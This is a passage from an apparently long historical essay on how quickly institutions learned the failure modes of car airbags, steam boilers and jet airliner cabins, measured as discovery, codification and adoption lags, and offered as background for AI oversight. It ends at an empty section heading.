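# How fast institutions learned the failure modes of earlier technologies, and what that suggests for AI oversight

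## What does it mean to learn how a technology fails, and how can the speed be measured?

New technologies usually come into use before anyone knows all the ways they can go wrong. Engineers test for the failures they expect, and other failures turn up in service. Regulators, insurers, courts and professional bodies then have to work out what happened and change what people build and do. Steam power, aviation, medicine and software have all gone through this process, at very different speeds. Artificial intelligence is still early in it, and the older cases are some of the limited evidence on how long the remaining stages may take.

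A technology can be in wide use for decades before its users know why it fails. Steam engines had been in use for generations when the US government gave its first scientific research contract in 1830 to an institute in Philadelphia to find out why steamboat boilers exploded, as Shields notes in *Safety Engineering*.

The car airbag is a smaller case with unusually good records. Airbags save far more people than they hurt. *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 review by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates that they had saved about 27,000 lives by mid-2008. But the first models inflated so hard that they could kill a child or small adult who was too close, even in otherwise survivable crashes. More than 290 people died this way.

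A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a technology can go wrong, such as metal fatigue in an aircraft cabin. An *incident* is an event in which a failure caused harm or broke a safety limit, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Organisations draw these boundaries differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm in its policy paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). NIST, the US standards agency, includes attacks on AI systems alongside misuse, malfunction and unintended actions in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk must materialise before it is reported as one of seven design choices. Bodies that use different definitions will publish different totals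 for the same technology in the same year.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which failures could occur, counted in flights, passenger-miles, patients or model runs. Oversight is *mature* when institutions know most of the serious failure modes, standards cover them, trained people apply the standards, and investigators find and share new failures quickly. Harm can continue even under mature oversight. NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades* estimates that occupants of the average vehicle on the road in 2012 had a 56% lower risk of death than occupants of the average vehicle in the late 1950s. Yet crashes were still the leading cause of death in 2006 for Americans at every age from 4 to 34.

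### What builds up, and with what delay

People build up incident knowledge, written standards and practitioner judgement after a technology arrives. Incident knowledge is the set of events that someone has investigated and explained. Written standards turn some of that knowledge into instructions that people who never saw the incidents can follow. Practitioner judgement is the skill, often unwritten, that experienced people use to notice when something is going wrong.

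Knowledge inside a company, public knowledge and standards need not develop together. In 1972 Ford put passenger airbags into a test fleet of 1,000 cars, with a dashboard label warning about the right front seat, according to a court motion that Orlando Weekly reported. A plaintiff's motion is not a neutral source, but if it is right, people inside the company had seen the danger 24 years before a federal rule of November 1996 required new and stronger warning labels. During those years, what they knew did not become public knowledge or a standard.

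Three delays separate a technology's first regular use from the point at which most of it is protected against a given failure. The *discovery lag* is the time from first regular use until people recognize a failure mode and its cause. The *codification lag* is the time from then until there is a written standard or rule. The *adoption lag* is the time from the standard until most of the equipment or practice it covers follows it.

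US workplace rules suggest that codification can be slow even when somebody already understands the hazard. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the congressional audit office, found that standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years to develop, and more than seven years on average. Officials and outside experts blamed added procedure, shifting priorities and strict court review. These figures probably understate the lag as defined here, because GAO timed the agency's own work on a standard, and an agency can take up a hazard long after others have understood it. In an example from testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended a rule on explosive dust, and two years later a sugar-dust explosion at a refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers. Nearly six years after the recommendation, the witness was still asking for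 the rule.

Some of the time is spent deciding how to word a warning. When NHTSA drafted its airbag label, it proposed to say that airbags may kill unbelted children and infants in rear-facing seats. Parents of children who had died wanted a flat instruction not to put children in front. Nobody in the dispute doubted the cause of the deaths, but officials feared that such an instruction would turn people against airbags altogether. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) describes many meetings before the agency accepted the stronger text.

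### How long a safety feature takes to spread

The best-known figure for adoption is that a new car safety feature typically takes about 30 years to reach 95% of vehicles on the road in the United States. It comes from *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012), a study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, the American car insurers' research body. The study matched each model's features to national registration data, fitted a statistical curve to the years already observed, and projected it forward, assuming 10 million new vehicles a year.

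| Feature | Continuously on sale from (model year) | Forecast to reach 95% of vehicles | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver front airbag | 1984 | 2016 | 32 |
| Antilock brakes | 1985 | 2015 | 30 |
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 2029 | 34 |
| Driver side airbag | 1995 | 2026 | 31 |
| Forward collision warning | 2000 | 2049 | 49 |

These are forecasts, and at least one has slipped. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) moves stability control from 2029 to 2034. A likely reason is that cars last longer. The National Safety Council gives the average age of an American passenger vehicle as 12.8 years, up about 10% in a decade. The 2012 figures also count a feature as present if the buyer could have ordered it, even if the buyer didn't. Counted that way, 36% of vehicles had automatic emergency braking in 2023, but only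 an estimated 28% actually had it. NHTSA forecast a slower spread of driver airbags than the insurers did, reaching roughly 92% of vehicles by 2020.

Most of the 30 years is the time it takes to replace older vehicles. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012) calculates that, with about 240 million registered vehicles and 10 million new ones a year, a feature fitted to every new car from the day it was introduced would still need at least 24 years to reach the whole fleet. The insurers' model gives a similar estimate for collision warning. If all new vehicles had it from 2013, 95% of the fleet would have it by 2034, fifteen years sooner than on the existing trend.

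The 30-year figure counts from first sale, so it is not strictly an adoption lag. Carmakers often sell a feature for years as an option on expensive models before any rule requires it. Federal law required front airbags in all cars built after 1 September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. The forecast date for reaching 95% is 18 or 19 years after those deadlines.

The measured speed depends about as much on the end point chosen as on the starting point. Side airbags took ten years to reach a quarter of vehicles and only five more to reach half, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Front airbags were available on 88% of vehicles in 2010 and were forecast to take another six years to reach 95%. The time a feature takes to reach "most" vehicles can therefore be a few years or decades, depending on whether "most" means half the fleet or nearly all of it.

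Cars are also a slow case because the fix is built into the car, so it spreads only as old cars are replaced. Habits can change much faster, since people can change them in the cars they already own. In 1996, 78% of parents in a safety campaign's survey thought it safe for young children to ride in front of a passenger airbag; by 2002 only 18% did. The share who said they carried infants in the front seat fell from 16% to 1% in four years.

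### Where the measurements go wrong

The time it took to discover that airbags could kill depends on the start date. *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, in Invention & Technology, reports that an inventor filed for an airbag patent in August 1952. General Motors sold up to 10,000 cars with airbags in the 1974 to 1976 model years and then stopped. Continuous sale began in the 1984 or 1985 model year, depending on the source, and Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its cars for 1990. NHTSA confirmed the first airbag death in 1991. The discovery lag is therefore 39 years from the patent filing, 17 from General Motors' first sales, six or seven from the start of continuous sale, or one from Chrysler's change. The date of wide adoption is also unclear. NHTSA's public history calls front airbags "widely adopted" by 1987, but the insurers' data show them available on just 3% of registered vehicles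 in 1990.

The common claim that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients has the same problem. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three estimates came to 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process. One added together separate studies of separate phases, and allowing for the spread in just one phase could raise the total to 23 years. Only one paper followed a treatment into practice. These lags are also not fixed. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses why a pandemic vaccine might need 17 months instead.

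The number of harmful events can rise while the rate, which divides those events by exposure, falls. If use grows tenfold while deaths grow fivefold, the rate halves. According to Automotive Fleet, airbag deaths peaked in 1997 at 53, including 31 children, at a time when millions of new airbags were going onto the road. To account for this growth, *Air Bag Crash Investigations*, by Kindelberger, Chidester and Ferguson, divides deaths by registered vehicle-years. One vehicle-year is one airbag-equipped vehicle registered for one year. On that measure, NHTSA reports that child deaths fell from 80 per 100 million vehicle-years in 1996–97 to less than 0.01 in 2008–09.

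The choice of denominator is also a judgement. Kindelberger and his co-authors note that vehicle-years do not measure how often a child sat in front of an airbag. They preferred vehicle-years because dividing by the number of children in the front seat would have hidden the effect of moving children to the back, which was a large part of the remedy. An exposure measure that counts only people near a hazard will miss any fix that works by keeping people away from it.

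The count of failures also rises when investigators search harder. NHTSA expanded its airbag investigations in 1996, and in 2000 it improved its search of the national file of fatal crashes, which revealed more deaths that nobody had tied to airbags. Kindelberger and colleagues believe the resulting list is close to complete for minor and moderate crashes, so the finished series is probably sound. Someone following the monthly totals in the late 1990s would have had a harder time telling new deaths from newly found ones. A random sample can also miss a rare failure for years. The government's sample of crashes, an obvious source for a statistician, was designed to describe ordinary crashes and did not contain a single airbag death until 1997, six years after investigators had confirmed the first.

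The choice of cases is the hardest problem to correct. Famous disasters produce inquiries and archives and attract historians, while a technology whose designers got the dangerous part right early leaves few records and is seldom included in comparisons. Some of the papers that Morris and his co-authors reviewed have the opposite bias, because they start with celebrated advances and trace the research backwards, which leaves out research that stalled. Steam, aviation, medicine and software all have well-known failures, so lags drawn from them may well be longer than those of a typical technology. Even the direction of this bias is uncertain, because a notorious accident can also lead to a rule sooner.

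### Four dates

Technologies as different as boilers and software can be roughly compared using four dates: when regular use began, when investigators understood the cause of a failure, when the first effective rule was introduced, and when the rate of harm began a sustained fall. Patents, prototypes and abandoned trials don't count as regular use, and warnings and rules that changed little don't count as effective. For example, NHTSA issued its first public warning about child seats and airbags in 1991, but the deaths kept rising for six years.

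| Date | Deaths from front airbags in the US |
|---|---|
| Start of regular use | 1984–85 model years |
| Cause understood | 1991 (first confirmed death) to 1993 (first confirmed death of a child) |
| First effective rule | March 1997 |
| Sustained fall in harm | From 1998; one confirmed death in 2008 |

That makes a discovery lag of six to nine years and a codification lag of four to six. The March 1997 rule relaxed the requirements by letting manufacturers certify airbags with an easier test, so they could install less forceful ones. A stricter rule followed in 2000 and covered all new light vehicles by September 2007. By 2012, regulators had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles of model year 2004 or later, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NHTSA Extending Air Bag Deactivation Rule* (2012).

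The third date alone does not explain the fourth. Kindelberger and colleagues found that children died less often in front of the redesigned, gentler airbags than in front of the older ones in every year they compared, as one would expect if the redesign worked. But deaths per vehicle-year were also falling for the older airbags, in cars that no new rule had affected, and the researchers credit the campaign to put children in the back seat.

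## Why did exploding steam boilers take most of a century to control?

Steam engines pumped water out of British mines for most of the eighteenth century with few explosions. Bartrip reports in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that their boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch. After 1800 engineers began to use pressures above 30 pounds, which made engines cheaper to run, and explosions became common. The United States passed a law in 1852 that sharply reduced explosions on passenger steamboats, but it had no common code for boilers on land until 1914. Britain had no rules for factory boilers until 1902.

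### How a boiler bursts

The boiler of a Mississippi steamboat was a cylinder of wrought iron about a quarter of an inch thick, with wide tubes called flues running through it. Hot gas from the fire passed through the flues and heated the surrounding water, which kept the iron from overheating. If the water fell below the top of the flues, the bare metal could glow red and soften. Steam pressure could then crush a flue or tear the shell open. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, puts the usual depth of water above the flues at one inch on a steamboat, compared with about 14 inches on a locomotive.

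Boiler water was most likely to run low when the boat was standing still. The pumps that fed the boiler ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fires going to save time on departure. Explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). A separately driven pump, called the "doctor", solved the problem and came into wide use shortly before 1852.

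A boiler with plenty of water could also burst. Corrosion thinned the plates, cracks formed at rivet holes, and some makers used poor iron. The safety valve, which lets steam out above a set pressure, worked only if people left it alone. British boiler-minders put bricks on the valves to raise the pressure. One American captain jumped on his boat's valve during a race and swore he would beat the other boat or blow up. But river engineers also had a good reason to want extra pressure, because a strong current could throw an underpowered boat onto the rocks.

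Much of a boiler explosion's force came from the hot water. Under pressure, water stays liquid well above its normal boiling point, and when the boiler shell ruptures, part of it turns to steam at once. By Bernhardt's figures, a cubic foot of boiler water at 60 to 70 pounds of pressure holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

### What people believed about the cause

Engineers knew from experience that low water and explosions went together, but they disagreed about why. One theory was that water broke down into oxygen and hydrogen inside the boiler and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that cold water pumped onto red-hot iron flashed into steam with enough force to burst the shell. Some people blamed electricity. Many rivermen thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, so they had little reason to worry about a slow rise.

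The Franklin Institute, the Philadelphia body that received the first federal research money, tested these theories between 1831 and 1836. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the equipment as a small glass boiler with brass ends and an iron one, three feet long, in a brick furnace. When the researchers injected water into an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and adding more water made it fall further. They also showed that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen. In a quarry outside the city, they raised the pressure in a boiler gradually until it exploded.

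The researchers had less success with fusible metal, an alloy that was supposed to melt and give warning when a boiler overheated. French law already required it, but the researchers found that steam pressure could force some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which made it unreliable. Alexander Dallas Bache, who led the work, proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube to protect it from the pressure.

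These findings reached few of the people who ran boilers. The report had a print run of only 500 copies, though it also appeared in the Institute's own journal. Langlois and colleagues find that people in the later debates over reform were still confused about what caused explosions. In 1849 the Patent Office issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the study, but engineers still had to be willing to read about the subject. Bernhardt quotes a captain who saw the steamer Knoxville blow up at New Orleans in December 1850. The captain said that a boy had offered the Knoxville's engineer a pamphlet on explosions that same day, and the engineer had replied that he understood his business.

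### Two American laws

In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Less than three months later, Congress passed the first federal safety law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. The Act required steamboat boilers to be inspected every six months but did not specify any test. The owner applied for the inspection and paid the inspector's five-dollar fee, which was the inspector's only income from the job. Captains had to open the safety valve at stops to keep the pressure down, but the Act did not require them to keep enough water in the boilers, although a failed bill of 1832 would have. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

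In August 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a much stronger system for passenger steamers. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Cold water stores little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler leaks or splits in the test without exploding. The limit for a new high-pressure boiler was 110 pounds per square inch, which meant a test at 165. Boats needed a way to feed water to their boilers even when stopped. Engineers and pilots needed a yearly licence, and they could lose it for negligence or for failing to tell inspectors about a serious accident. Anyone who weighed down a safety valve faced a fine of $200 and up to 18 months in prison. Nine supervising inspectors had to meet at least once a year to set rules for the service.

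Little of this depended on the Franklin Institute's discoveries. A Philadelphia committee had already recommended in 1817 that boilers be tested like gun barrels and that one safety valve be kept under lock. A bill for pressure tests was before the U.S. Congress in the mid-1840s. A pressure test finds a weak boiler whether or not the tester believes that hydrogen causes explosions. Politics therefore explains more of the delay than ignorance does. Many members of Congress thought the government should not regulate private boats.

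The Evans safety guard, the part of the new system that drew most directly on the Institute's research, did badly. It used fusible metal to warn of overheating. The Treasury promoted it, and by 1855 hundreds of steamboats carried one. Engineers called the guards "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery to the devices. Bernhardt finds that the guards apparently did not work well, and the engineers' resistance ended their use by the early 1860s. The engineers seem to have judged the guards better than the government experts did, although the engineers also had an interest in protecting their own independence.

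The law took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853 and elsewhere on 1 March, according to U.S. Congress. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* explained that year that the law exempted ferries, tugs, towing boats and steamers under 150 tons. A few weeks earlier, the magazine had complained that most steamboats in its district were still not ready. Poor compliance with the pressure limit lasted longer. Bernhardt reports that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170.

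### How much did the 1852 law achieve?

The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that an unregulated system had failed and that federal rules fixed it. The economist Langlois and colleagues, also economists, dispute that the unregulated system had failed. They combined a corrected list of explosions on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries with estimates of traffic in person-miles (one person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile). Explosions fell from 80 per billion person-miles in 1825 to 8 in 1852 and 2 in 1860.

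Traffic grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, while the paper's figures imply that explosions rose from 4 in the first year to 16 in the last. Each mile of travel became safer, but newspapers reported more disasters, so people at the time understandably thought the problem was getting worse.

Langlois and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of the laws separately from this trend. They modeled the logarithm of the explosion rate using the year, the average age of the fleet, a measure of crowding, and a variable for the 1852 law that switches from 0 to 1 in 1853. With age and crowding held constant, the explosion rate fell by about 16% a year, and it dropped by a further 65% once the 1852 law was in force. The extra drop in deaths was about 83%. A similar variable for the 1838 law never had a statistically significant effect.

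They then estimated what would have happened without the second law, by projecting the relationships of the years before inspection forward to 1860.

| Year | Actual explosions per billion person-miles | Projected without the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 1854 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| 1855 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 1856 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 1857 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1858 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 1859 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

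Multiplying the projected rate by each year's traffic gives about 130 explosions over the eight years, but fewer than 50 happened. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, because the projected rate kept falling and the actual one did not. If the projection is right, much of the law's effect was to bring an improvement forward by several years.

The paper is a first draft with some slips. Two of its tables give slightly different rates for 1854 and 1856. It reports a statistic of 5.31 for a test of whether the relationships changed after the law, but its printed figures give about 3.9. Both numbers are above the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion holds. The projected rate for 1853 is also higher than the actual rate in 1851 or 1852, which makes the law look a little more effective than it should.

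I would worry more about the choice of person-miles, except that the raw figures allow a check.

 

Boats carried more people over time, and a fuller boat lowers the number of explosions per person-mile even if its boiler is no safer. Between 1825–29 and 1848–52, explosions per person-mile fell by nearly 80%, but explosions per ton of shipping fell by only about half. Tonnage probably understates the improvement, since boats also became faster and ran on more days a year. After 1852, the rate fell by about 70% on either measure. Boilers were therefore probably getting safer before effective regulation, as Langlois and colleagues argue, though by less than their main figures suggest. The evidence that the second law worked is stronger, which supports Burke's account on that point.

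Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, but their own results give this little support. When they moved the switch in their model to 1850, just after the Patent Office report, it had no significant effect. Separate pumps, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends also spread around 1850 and may have caused some of the later drop.

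### Britain: inspection without a law

British factory boilers had no equivalent of the 1852 law, and recorded explosions rose every decade until the 1870s.

| Decade | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 |

The table exaggerates the rise in danger, because the early totals almost certainly miss many explosions and the number of boilers grew enormously. Still, Bartrip finds that deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869.

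Until the 1880s a coroner's inquest was the only regular way to investigate boiler explosions, and coroners could act only when somebody had died. Jurors rarely understood boilers and usually returned a verdict of accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that people took this verdict as permission to carry on as before. Expert witnesses could have helped, but nobody had settled who should pay them. When the Barnstaple coroner asked for an expert at the Treasury's expense in 1870, the Home Office refused.

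In 1855 Fairbairn and 271 steam users in Manchester formed an association that employed its own boiler inspectors, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. Insurance companies began to offer inspection with their policies in 1859. By 1870 fewer than 20,000 boilers were under independent inspection, less than a fifth of the national total. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down, and some of these boilers later exploded.

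Parliament acted only after a run of bad explosions, the last of which killed 16 people at Batley. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required explosions to be reported to the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, and let the Board hold inquiries. It did not require boilers to be inspected or their operators to be licensed. Deaths had already fallen from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 37 in 1882, so the Act cannot explain most of the decline.

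Historians disagree about what brought explosions under control. Bartrip doubts that private inspection did much, because it covered so few boilers and attracted owners who were careful anyway. He points to better construction, including the use of mild steel from 1865. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, gives more credit to inspection by insurers. In the 1860s about 6 British boilers in 10,000 exploded each year, but only about 2 in 10,000 of those that insurers inspected. By the 1880s insurers covered about half of all boilers.

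A rough calculation suggests that Fressoz's explanation could account for the fall in explosions. If a fifth of boilers were inspected and exploded at a rate of 2 per 10,000, and the average for all boilers was 6, the uninspected ones exploded at a rate of 7. Raising the inspected share to half would lower the average to 4.5, close to the British rate of 4.9 in 1882–92. This assumes that inspection itself made boilers safer. If careful owners were simply more likely to buy it, more inspection would have changed little, and better steel and construction would explain the fall instead.

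### France: rules before accidents

France regulated boilers before it had a boiler accident of its own. In 1823, when the country had only about 200 steam engines, the government required a safety valve out of the workers' reach, two fusible plates and a yearly inspection by a state mining engineer. In 1828 it added a formula for the minimum thickness of the metal:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness, d is the boiler's diameter and n is its highest working pressure in atmospheres. Wider boilers and higher pressures needed thicker metal, and the 3 added a fixed margin of thickness. Acting early was easier because there was little equipment to replace. Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament rejected a standard for steamboats in 1817.

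By the 1860s, after forty years of French regulation, French boilers exploded about as often as British ones. The yearly rates that Fressoz plots begin in 1864, and France dropped the thickness rule in 1865, so the rates cannot show whether the rule saved lives in the decades when it applied.

Fressoz does identify a weakness in French inspections. The mining engineers examined the outside of each boiler once a year and mainly checked that it had the required devices. British insurers inspected boilers five times a year, including once from the inside, and tracked corrosion. A thick boiler with the required devices could pass a French inspection while rusting inside. France began requiring yearly internal inspections in 1880.

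### The slowest case, and the lags compared

American boilers on land remained far more dangerous. From 1882 to 1892, about 20 in 10,000 exploded each year, roughly four times the British or French rate and nine times the German one. Many American boilers were in remote sawmills with cheap machinery and little supervision. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, according to a paper by computer scientist Nancy Leveson in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). In 1914, American mechanical engineers published national rules for building stationary boilers.

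The lags below take the Franklin Institute's report of 1836 as the date when investigators understood the main causes.

| Boilers | Discovery lag | Codification lag | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US passenger steamboats | 29 years from the first successful service in 1807 | 16 years to the 1852 law | Probably 1 to 2 years |
| US boilers on land | About 32 years from an 1804 engine patent | 78 years to the 1914 code | Unknown |
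| British factory boilers | About 36 years from 1800 | 46 years to the 1882 Act, 66 to the first safety rules | About 30 years for private inspection to reach half of boilers |
| French boilers | About 16 years from around 1820 | None, since rules came 13 years before the report | Short for the 1823 rules; only about 30% under inspection by users' associations in the early 1900s |

The discovery lags are the least certain. Engineers had linked explosions to low water before 1836, but Leveson dates a proper understanding of steam generation to well after 1850. A later discovery date would lengthen the discovery lags and shorten the codification lags by the same amount.

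The difference between American boats and American factories is harder to dismiss, because both had access to the same research. Steamboats, unlike factories, already needed federal papers to operate, so Congress could require an inspection to get them. Steamboat explosions also killed paying passengers in public, while most victims of factory explosions were workers.

### Leveson's comparison with software

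Leveson wrote her paper in the early 1990s to warn engineers who were using computers to control dangerous machines. She argues that boiler technology lagged behind engine technology, much as methods for writing reliable software lagged behind computer hardware. In both fields, people also adopted safety features before they understood the failures. Her software example is having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority answer. This protects against errors only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had cast doubt on that.

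People also blamed steamboat engineers for explosions that poor design had made likely, and Leveson finds operators blamed in the same way after aircraft and nuclear accidents. She also describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose manufacturer removed the usual hardware safety locks because it trusted the software. The machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the manufacturer eventually restored hardware protection.

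Leveson's steamboat history relies heavily on Burke, so it describes rising numbers of explosions without allowing for the growth in traffic. That weakens her picture of a technology out of control, but most of her comparison with software doesn't depend on that picture. An important difference between boilers and software is that boiler inspectors had a cheap, meaningful test long before they had a good theory. A boiler that holds water at 165 pounds per square inch will probably hold steam at 110, at least until it corrodes or overheats. Leveson found no comparable evidence for most of the methods software engineers were using, and she warned against writing them into safety standards before anyone had shown they worked.

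## How did airlines learn from their crashes?

The British manufacturer de Havilland tested the cabin of its Comet, the first jet airliner, much as inspectors tested steamboat boilers. Engineers pressurized it to twice the level expected in flight, and when nothing broke they concluded that it was safe at the normal level. The British authorities agreed, and the Comet began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. By April 1954 three Comets had broken up in the air.

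An overload test shows that a structure is strong on the day of the test, but repeated loads can crack metal at stresses far below those that would break it at once. Engineers call this fatigue, and the Comet was unusually exposed to it. Every flight stretched the pressurised cabin and then let it relax. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, where the air is much thinner. The pressure difference between the cabin and the air outside was about 50% greater than in general use, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the public inquiry into two of the crashes.

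### A reassuring test

Aircraft makers already tested wings for fatigue, because gusts had broken some wings unexpectedly early. They did not realize until about mid-1952 that cabins needed similar tests. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board, which set British standards for civil aircraft, proposed that makers pressurize a cabin 15,000 times. De Havilland took a section of cabin left over from its earlier tests and pressurized it about 16,000 times before a crack at the corner of a window ended the experiment. The company expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights in its life, so it took the result as proof of safety.

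*De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains the mistake. The earlier test at double pressure had strained the metal at the window corners so hard that it inadvertently made the metal more resistant to fatigue. The Comets in airline service had not been through that test, and their cabins could fail after roughly 1,000 flights. De Havilland had also used only the normal working pressure in the later fatigue test, although the board had proposed a higher one to allow for differences between cabins.

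### Three crashes

The first Comet to break up fell near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people. An Indian court of inquiry reported within four weeks and blamed a violent thunderstorm. On 10 January 1954 another Comet broke up near the island of Elba, in good weather, and 35 people died. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet passenger flights.

A committee of engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then looked for possible causes and thought fire the most likely. They considered fatigue in the wing, but the 1953 experiment had removed their doubts about the cabin. Much of the wreckage was still on the seabed when they ordered modifications to cover what the board's chairman called "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The minister's safety advisers admitted that nobody had found the cause and that they could not rule out a link with the Calcutta crash,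 but they recommended resuming flights. The Comets returned to service on 23 March, and 16 days later one crashed near Naples, killing 21 people.

The government withdrew the Comet's certificate and gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state research centre. Its investigators put a whole Comet cabin in a water tank and pumped water in and out to imitate one flight after another. As in a boiler test, the water limited the force of the failure, whereas a cabin full of air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The test aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurized flights, and after the equivalent of another 1,830 the cabin split at the corner of a window. Gauges later measured a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch there. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that figure was an average over a few inches of metal, so it missed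 the peak at the edge.

The wreckage of the Elba aircraft showed that it had failed in the same way as the Comet in the tank. Navy ships used underwater television to recover about 70% of the aircraft by the end of August. Scratches and paint on the wings came from pieces of the cabin, so the cabin must have burst while the wings were still attached. Investigators dropped wooden models from a balloon to see how the fragments would have fallen, and widened the search. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof holding two windows for radio aerials. Experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near a corner of one of these windows.

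The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer was not fully persuaded by the fatigue explanation. If a typical cabin lasted about 3,000 flights, he thought it improbable that two would fail after only about 1,000. The investigators replied that fatigue lives vary by a factor of at least nine, even between structures built to the same drawings. The three cabins had lasted 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights, so the longest life was only 3.4 times the shortest. The inquiry accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba and the probable cause at Naples. The official cause at Calcutta is still the storm, though the FAA treats that crash as the first of a series.

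The discovery lag was therefore a little over two years, compared with 29 for boilers on American steamboats. It was short partly because the fault was so severe. BOAC's whole fleet had flown only about 25,000 hours when the government grounded it. The investigators also had resources that were unavailable to coroners looking into boiler explosions.

### New rules, and a new approach to cracks

In July 1956, 17 months after the inquiry reported, British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that engineers had not already used for strength tests. The larger change was in how designers thought about cracks. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) calls the older approach "safe-life" design, in which engineers estimate how long a structure will last without significant cracking and retire it before then. The Comet showed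 that such an estimate could be badly wrong. In the late 1950s airliner designers adopted "fail-safe" design, which assumes that some cracks will appear. The structure must be able to carry the load with one part broken, and inspectors must be able to see the damage before it becomes dangerous.

The new approach had a gap because regulators did not at first require a full-scale test of every fail-safe design, and they later exempted some new aircraft that resembled ones already tested. They no longer allow that exemption.

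### Why fatigue came back

On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot length of cabin tore off Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. The pilots managed to land, but one flight attendant died and 65 people were hurt.

Boeing designed the 737 to be fail-safe. It divided the skin into panels about 10 inches across, bordered by metal straps. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that a small flap of skin opened and let the air out gently. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches. Boeing checked this by driving 15-inch blades through a pressurized cabin. It also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in service, without producing a major crack.

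Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) traces the failure to tiny cracks beside a row of rivets. Each was too small to worry about, but they lay in a line and suddenly joined into one tear longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop. Boeing's test had used a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, the glue between its metal sheets had failed in places, and 19 years of salty air had corroded the metal in the gaps.

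John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, calls the Aloha accident an "epistemic accident", meaning one that follows from a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. On this view, no amount of care could have ruled it out. That seems too generous to the industry, which by Downer's own account had long known that some early 737s had faults that made their skin crack, so engineers had grounds to test a badly bonded fuselage as well as a good one. The official investigators also criticized Aloha's maintenance, which the airline defended. Still, the particular way small cracks could join up does seem to have surprised the specialists.

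The Aloha accident shows that the length of a discovery lag depends on how narrowly one defines the failure mode. Engineers had understood cabin fatigue since 1954 but learned about linked cracks in old, corroded joints only in 1988. They could hardly have learned about them much sooner from aircraft in service, because the aircraft had to age first. Wanhill and colleagues note that the industry then put more emphasis on corrosion and on widespread small cracks in ageing aircraft.

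### Who investigates, and who can order a fix

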